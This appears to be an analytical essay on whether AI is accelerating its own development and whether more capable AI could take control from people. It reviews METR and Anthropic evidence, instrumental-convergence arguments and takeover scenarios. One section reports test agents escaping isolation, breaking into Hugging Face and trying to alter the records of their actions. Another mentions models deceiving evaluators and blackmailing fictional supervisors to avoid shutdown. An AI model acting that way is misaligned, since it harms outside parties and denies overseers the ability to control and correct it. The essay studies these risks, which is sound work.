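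If code output grows eightfold and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the result is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result barely changes when he varies how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. At one extreme, where each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, he concludes that they must have found uses for the rest.

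That conclusion depends on researchers spending their time sensibly, and Kwa himself doubts that they do. He says people at METR now produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. They may also write more code because it has become more fun, and AI code may be longer for the same task. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 would shrink Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the gain to about twofold.

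His own best guess is about 2.5, counting only the effect of coding agents. He says that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

If researchers get 2.8 times as much done, the company's models improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with labour to the power of 0.55 and with compute to the power of 0.45. With compute held fixed, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. So eight times the code might mean 1.8 times the progress, if the code is as good as it used to be. To double the pace through labour alone, each researcher would have to get 3.5 times as much done. Kwa thinks this would require AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding.

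### Asking the researchers

Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical staff said that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Value may have risen less than speed because people use some of the extra speed to do less important work.

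There is good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

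METR can't easily repeat the experiment. In February, METR (2026) reported that its new results were probably a poor guide to the real effect of AI. Some programmers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was busy, and then found it hard to say how long either job had taken. One of the original participants hesitated to come back because "I really like using AI!" This reluctance is some evidence that the tools have become useful, but it can't be used to estimate how much they speed up work.

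Anthropic once relied on a survey of its staff to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, mainly because of its own tests.

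By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were saying in informal polls that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because 12 times the individual output wouldn't mean 12 times the progress for the company.

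### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Anthropic's estimates of the overall effect were much lower than its employees' answers, but rose through the year. In April 2026, in the document it published with Mythos Preview, the company called the acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI, and said it came mostly from engineering and much less from research judgement. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was considerable but still less than twofold. In September, in the corresponding document for Opus 5.5, it estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

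The confidential version of the August statement was less certain than the public one. It gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the document's figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

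METR published its own measurements on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models and figures on the company's staff numbers, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR took no payment for the work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

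METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. For the public part of the evidence, it compared how fast scores on AECI rose before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

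| Models and method | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives both the range in the second row and the figure of 1.4. At the low end of the range, almost nothing has changed. The result also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, or the company may have understated it, and in either case an ordinary later year would look like an acceleration. The benchmarks also include only tasks that a computer or another model can grade. METR doesn't know whether Anthropic's models have improved as quickly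 at messier work, where good answers are harder to define.

To show that AI caused the acceleration, METR had to rule out other causes. It is confident that Anthropic did not simply speed up the growth of its training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa had reached nearly the same figure in July by a completely different method. Both estimates are rough, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

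Most of the speed-up came from people working with AI rather than from agents working alone, though METR was told to expect agents to do more by themselves soon. METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, and found none that were significant. But it changed its mind about this several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the result.

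Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

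His reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's own team disagreed somewhat about the findings. The findings do seem less likely to reflect bias because, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Even so, one careful inspection of one company is weak evidence about the whole industry.

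### Why the public trend looks steadier

The original Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks and covers models from every developer, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If AI were making research much faster across the industry, the best score should be rising more and more steeply. Its growth rate did increase once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

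That change came about because people found a better way to train models. AI can't have contributed much, since Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time. The rate of improvement has hardly changed since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, while AI went from writing a small share of the code to writing the vast majority of it.

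This is the strongest evidence against a large effect so far, and it seems to contradict METR. The main explanation is that METR included unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that without such models one could argue that nothing had changed except a single jump with Mythos. The two indexes also use different benchmarks, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. An effect that is recent, concentrated in one company and partly hidden would barely show in Epoch's figures yet. But if the unreleased models are as good as they appear in METR's data, later public releases should rise clearly above Epoch's line. If they don't, METR's estimate was probably too high.

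AI may also be helping research even if the slope is steady. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, as the economists' estimates suggest, part of AI's help may have gone into keeping progress at the same rate rather than speeding it up.

### Whether agents can do original research

An intelligence explosion would require machines to take over the judgement in research as well as the labour. They have become very good at reproducing research that people have already done. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce all the results of a published paper, given the code and data behind it. Anthropic says that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

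Original research is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers from a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

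Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a machine's work on their own question harshly. Other results are more favourable. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, which has lower standards than a main conference. They also cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety. That problem presumably had a clear measure of success, and agents do best on such problems. Kirgis and colleagues tested work closer to a senior researcher's, and the agents programmed well enough but failed because they lacked judgement. Anthropic had described its own speed-up in much the same way in April.

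OpenAI has tested its models on real problems from its own research, and Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the results have been flat. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails at some research debugging tasks that take OpenAI's experienced staff hours or days to complete. In Naam's view, the dramatic gains in mathematics and on puzzle benchmarks have not carried over to an AI lab's daily work. His evidence predates METR's report and concerns a different company, so he and METR could both be right, particularly if AI speeds up research mostly by helping people rather than replacing them.

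### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a chain reaction. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software takes twice as much research effort as the one before, but better software raises total research effort by only 20 per cent because people still do the most important work. The next doubling then takes about 1.7 times as long as the last, unless the company buys more chips or hires more people.

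AI companies buy more chips every year, so their progress can speed up even when the feedback from automating AI research is too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, calculated that the feedback was still too weak in 2026. That calculation predates METR's report on Anthropic, and a doubled pace would put the company closer to the threshold for self-sustaining gains than earlier figures implied. It would not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which depends on how much further each new model speeds up the work, because METR measured the total speed-up so far.

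To find out whether AI is already speeding up AI research, researchers would need to know how a company divides its spending between staff, experiments and running its own AI systems, and how much faster its work goes with each new model. Anthropic showed METR some of these figures, then removed most of the important evidence from the published report. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such data from every leading AI company, because a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside noticed.

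## Would far more capable machines take control from people?

Greater ability doesn't automatically bring control. A chess program on a phone can beat any human player, but the phone's owner can still switch it off, and ministers give orders to civil servants who know far more than they do. So even if an intelligence explosion left people far behind, anyone who predicted a takeover would need a further argument. A takeover here means that people lose the ability to direct or stop the AI systems that shape the world, suddenly or gradually.

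The best-known argument is that almost any goal would lead a sufficiently capable machine to seek power. This argument has serious gaps. People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over one decision after another, and this possibility is harder to dismiss because it depends on fewer assumptions.

### From a harmless goal to a harmful machine

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to get more computers and energy, because they would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

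Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, called these tendencies "drives". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines them as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought designers might be able to prevent the harm. But he doubted that simple barriers would work, because a machine with a reason to rewrite its own code would try to get around a ban on doing so.

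Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine with a goal like that than one with human values.

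Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts, if there are any. He is answering the objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise that destroying people to calculate pi is wrong.

His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The pi machine would calculate more digits with more computers and none if someone switched it off. People might switch it off, and they use land and energy that could go to computers. It would cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits. If it expected more digits from a world without people, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". On this view, years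 of good behaviour from a machine that depends on people would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them.

Giving a machine a modest goal might not keep it from seeking more resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count. This happens only if no other action would serve its goal better and the extra checks use up nothing it is designed to value, so a designer could avoid it by building in a penalty for effort.

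Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill in their tax returns, but do it to avoid trouble. The machine he describes would likewise seek power as a means to an end, without feeling any urge to.

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post by two philosophers about their paper in the journal *Ratio*, reduces the argument to two premises. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. The paper objects that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding means to ends, but a machine that outdid people at everything would presumably also be better at reflecting on whether its ends were worth pursuing. The ambiguity is real, but a machine might need only skill at planning to be dangerous.

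 A machine could plan brilliantly without ever questioning its goal, and one that did question it might keep it anyway, as people usually do.

### Is the wish to dominate a product of evolution?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He says humans have both because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, but engineers have no reason to build the desire into an intelligent machine. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in a 2019 article that the urge to dominate is a trait of social animals that compete for status, and that intelligence alone doesn't create it.

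This is a good reply to films in which a machine comes to hate its makers, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who had already accepted the point about evolution. He wrote that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, reproduction, rivals or its reputation. His machine takes resources because they are useful, just as a company that diverts a river to cool a power station deprives the fish of it without wishing to dominate them.

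A power-seeking machine might not try to destroy anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare it with a state, which can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, partly because it may care a little about those competitors' people. But states also hold back because their rivals can hurt them, and people might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. People could also survive but no longer govern themselves, as usually happens after a conquest.

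### What follows if the goals are random?

A more damaging criticism is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Bostrom conflates the two, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separate them. Gallow admits that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is still very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

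A common answer is that a superintelligence would face little downside in acquiring power. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the machine's desires, which we can't do under the orthogonality thesis. He has a point, but one downside is the risk of failure, which should fall as the machine's ability rises, whatever it wants.

Gallow then tests Bostrom's second thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that nobody knows what she wants. Each way the world could turn out gets a random number that says how well it would satisfy her. For any action she might take, he calculates:

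expected satisfaction = sum over all outcomes of (satisfaction × probability given the action)

Sia chooses the action with the highest total. If random desires make one action more likely than its alternatives, the choice is "convergent" in a weak sense.

He finds that an agent making a single decision has no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement. If two actions have different expected results, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first.

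He does find a few biases. When desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. In a series of decisions, she also tends to keep her desires unchanged and to choose actions that give her more choices later.

Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between prizes A and B, or change her desires so that she will certainly choose A. The three possible outcomes are that she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If the values of these outcomes are random and independent, each has a one in three chance of being the best, so Sia keeps her desires two times out of three.

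The bias towards more choices works similarly. In one game, Sia is offered ten prizes, a new one each day, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits on the first day nine times out of ten, even though she doesn't particularly like waiting.

Gallow warns that this is different from a bias towards staying alive. If playing Russian roulette led to further decisions and the safe option ended the game, random desires would tend to favour roulette. He also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's later claim that the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

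That conclusion seems right, because logic alone can't show that an agent with random goals would probably cause disaster. But the bias towards keeping options open could matter more than Gallow suggests. If nearly all of an agent's possible plans begin with getting money and computing power, its best plan probably does too, even if every plan is equally likely to suit it. Real decisions might look like this when the job is running a company for ten years, but not when it is buying milk.

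The assumption of random goals is also unrealistic. Gallow himself notes that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. This lowers the risk if the training rewards what developers intend. If developers reward a system for succeeding at long tasks without noticing how it succeeded, they may also be rewarding it for taking access and resources it should have left alone.

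Some philosophers also reject goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow supports most strongly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has a reason to take those means. This may be correct about what counts as irrational, but it is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that compares possible futures by its present goal will still tend to prefer those in which it keeps pursuing that goal.

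### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this debate gives intelligence too much importance. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they replace it with two concepts, capability and power. A system that can design a better engine has a capability, but it has power only if it can change things in the world, which requires money, equipment, legal permission or people who carry out its instructions. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI and keeping it in check.

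Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology and compare it to electricity, but they don't mean that it is harmless or dull. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as a claim about the long chain of causes between a new AI ability and its effects on society. People can intervene at many points along that chain. In their view, the main limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems themselves, so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. This is why they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

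Narayanan and Kapoor separate control from alignment. Alignment means giving a system the goals its makers intend, while control means limiting what it can do, whatever its goals are. A bank audits its clerks and restricts their access to the vault, so it doesn't have to be certain each one is honest. They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

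The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, replied that evolution is unlikely to have brought human abilities anywhere near the maximum. Chalmers had made a similar argument. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so better AI makes people more capable too.

That answer works only while people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers are far better than people at chess, where a human partner now adds little to a good program. If the same happened in military planning or AI research, the machines on a team might make the decisions and a person might only approve them. Chan and colleagues point out that the usual checks on power, such as those between states or between branches of government, work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others.

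The guide also calls the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", and says that many limits on AI's power are external "and should be". The thesis describes how people could stay in charge, but its prediction would be wrong if companies and governments removed those limits because they were expensive.

### Sudden seizure

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat sudden and gradual loss of control as separate chains of events, and insist that evidence for one link isn't evidence for the whole chain. They also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain a real say over the future.

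In a sudden takeover, machines with unintended goals would gain control of important computers, money or weapons before people could stop them. Besides being very capable, the machines would have to act with little supervision, have access to important resources, keep running when people tried to shut them down, and plan well against opponents. Safeguards would also have to be weak.

This route generally requires an intelligence explosion, or some other way for one system to get far ahead. Without a large lead, a hostile system would face other companies and states with machines nearly as capable as it is. Bostrom makes his strongest claims about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and admits that nobody fully understands how competition would change those claims.

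People could also use AI to seize power. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Within a country, a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If machines did those jobs, far fewer people would be able to refuse.

According to TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and nearly all their information. He therefore expects that people could lose a great deal of influence to the people who control AI.

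### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. Economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work, they would need people less. A government funded mostly by taxing machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich countries.

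Competition would speed up the handover of decisions to machines. If one company has a person check every decision and its rival lets a machine decide in a second, the first may have to copy its rival or close. People could lose control even if each handover were voluntary, and even sensible, and every machine did exactly what its owner asked. These losses of control could also reinforce one another, for example if companies run largely by AI used their profits to lobby for laws that suited them.

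People can delegate tasks to machines without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people keep effective control if they retain the right to decide, have something to replace the machines with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. An airline that relies on autopilot can go back to human pilots as long as it still trains them. After thirty years without training any, it would still have the right to go back, but it would have no pilots ready to fly.

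Kulveit and colleagues may be too pessimistic about governments. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, and Norway's oil income hasn't ended its democracy. But pensioners vote and have working children, and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Nobody knows how well such institutions would hold up if most citizens had no economic importance.

People could gradually lose control in this way even without an intelligence explosion, as long as machines can do most work about as well as people and more cheaply. An explosion would speed up the process and leave people less time to notice it. Ruling out an explosion therefore answers only the argument that machines would take over suddenly.

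### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether AI systems stay within the limits people set. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data), and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

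In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

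METR concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This looks like a small version of what Omohundro described. The agents took information that was useful for their task from Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. They didn't need an evolved urge to dominate to do this, so Pinker's argument doesn't rule out such behavior.

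METR found nothing in the attack that amounted to a lasting bid for power. An agent interested in a test's scoring has little reason to want control of anything once the test is over, and about 500 of the agents didn't join the attack. The attempt to alter the records is perhaps the most worrying detail, because people rely on those records to find out what agents have done.

OpenAI's next model had a similar problem. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had therefore not solved the problem more than two months after the break-in, but its staff could still detect it and withhold the model.

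There is also some evidence of machines resisting shutdown, though only from simulations. TVW mentions reports of models that tried to deceive their evaluators or to blackmail fictional supervisors who planned to switch them off. This is the closest observed behaviour to that of Omohundro's chess robot. Current models can behave this way, but researchers invented the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

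These events conflict with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that the risks of AI arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", because the systems that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The break-in also makes it harder to believe that control is fairly easy, since one of the world's leading AI companies failed to keep its agents isolated. But people then contained the agents, brought in outside investigators and held back a valuable product, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to behave. It helped that the agents were not trying to keep running somewhere else.

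### Why the world might change slowly

Even superhuman machines might take a long time to transform the world. Chan and colleagues give three reasons: scientific experiments take time, new technologies need supply chains for specialised materials, and companies must comply with regulations. A better battery, for example, might need a new mine to supply one of its metals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe delays that follow a working invention. Developers have to turn an AI model into a usable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the well-known expense. A more capable machine could propose an excellent replacement, but people would still have to pay for it, approve it and install it without closing the airports.

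Such delays would also make a sudden takeover harder. A machine that needs factories, power stations and repairs depends on people, who can refuse to cooperate if they realise what is happening. Machines might also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they were superhuman at everything else, which would give people more time to prepare.

But seizing power doesn't always require new technology. People have overthrown governments in a few days with ordinary weapons and a few well-placed supporters. A machine could also try to use existing weapons, money and networks, and regulation wouldn't slow it down if it ignored the rules.

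Delays can also hurt defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. The virus spreads from person to person on its own, while the vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and given to each person individually.

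## Is the dispute one between scientists and transhumanists?

By the autumn of 2026, scientists disagreed with one another about the Singularity, and so did transhumanists, who want technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Several of the most eminent scientists in the field had warned that an intelligence explosion might be coming, while other scientists thought the idea was nonsense. Transhumanists disagreed about whether to welcome an explosion, prevent it or hurry it along. People often describe the argument as one between scientists, who know what computers can do, and transhumanists, who are inclined to believe that technology will soon take humans beyond those limits. That description was roughly accurate in 2009 but badly out of date by 2026.

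### How the two camps formed

The idea originated with scientists. Good had worked with Turing during the war. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but he counts Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among the founding figures of AI who have defended it.

Few of Good's colleagues took up the idea, and in the 1990s the people who talked about it most were enthusiasts outside the universities. The best known were the Extropians, a mostly Californian group that formed around the philosopher Max More and his magazine *Extropy*. They wanted longer lives, greater intelligence, the settlement of space and very little government. Some arranged to have their bodies frozen after death in case doctors could one day revive them. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all posted to their email list. Some people in these circles called themselves Singularitarians,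 meaning they thought the Singularity was desirable and intended to help bring it about. Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for them when he was about twenty.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which originally planned to build a self-improving AI. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

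Kurzweil's 2005 book introduced the idea to a much larger public. His followers could attend an annual Singularity Summit and, a few years later, take courses at Singularity University, which he co-founded. He predicted when the Singularity would come, foresaw an end to ageing and hoped to recreate his dead father as a computer program, so journalists found it easy to describe the Singularity as a religion for engineers.

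The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, responded in 2009 with a panel of researchers led by its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Bart Selman. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. In its report, the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. Thorstad quotes the panel's complaint about a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" and overlook everything else. Horvitz told the *New York Times* that summer that such ideas had something in common with the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful to heaven.

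The panel did ask for more research on how to check that complex systems behave as intended, so it took at least part of the subject seriously. Its scepticism about an intelligence explosion made sense at the time. No program in 2009 could turn a plain-English request into useful software, so Good's loop had no obvious first step.

Even then, some people belonged to both camps. Shane Legg, a computer scientist whose doctoral thesis was on machine superintelligence, met the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became an early backer of Legg's new company, DeepMind. Legg later co-wrote the report in which Genewein and colleagues say that human-level AI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete goal within a decade.

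### Scientists who now give the warning

Horvitz told the BBC in 2015 that he didn't expect people to lose control of intelligent machines. In September 2026 he co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, which urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Besides Hinton and Bengio, his co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for helping to create reinforcement learning.

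This is a smaller change of view than it seems. The paper calls its evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed", and mentions extinction only as a possible outcome "at the extreme". *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) also reports that the authors consider an explosion far from certain. A careful person could have thought an explosion unlikely in 2009, when there was no sign of one, and worth preparing for in 2026, when AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them.

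The 22 signatures also don't show how common the view is, because people who organise a joint paper naturally approach colleagues likely to agree. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Pachocki, Horvitz and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper doesn't commit their companies to anything.

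The author list also mixes the two camps. It includes Hilary Greaves, a philosopher known for defending longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Clark published a short story in *Import AI 458* that tries to imagine a positive singularity, so a person can evidently hope for a Singularity and warn governments about it in the same year.

Some individuals' warnings that autumn went further than the paper. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The American news site Common Dreams gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent and reports his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

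Paul Christiano's change of mind was the most telling. He helped invent the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers so that it learns to give the kind they prefer. For years he had argued, against Yudkowsky among others, that AI would take off fairly gradually and that researchers could make it safe. Then, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He didn't think any part of the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

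Christiano gives the same reasons as Chan and colleagues, but puts them more strongly. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano thinks fully automating AI research could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made since the invention of the transformer nearly a decade ago. Christiano also thinks that reinforcement learning may teach agents to seek power and hide what they are doing, and that recent incidents show this worry is more than theoretical.

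By November, Christiano was putting numbers on the risk. Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10 per cent for an actual AI takeover in that time. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply that such a system would have about a 30 per cent chance of taking control before the year was out. These are one man's guesses, and he calls his forecast of when machines will fully automate AI research "extremely uncertain".

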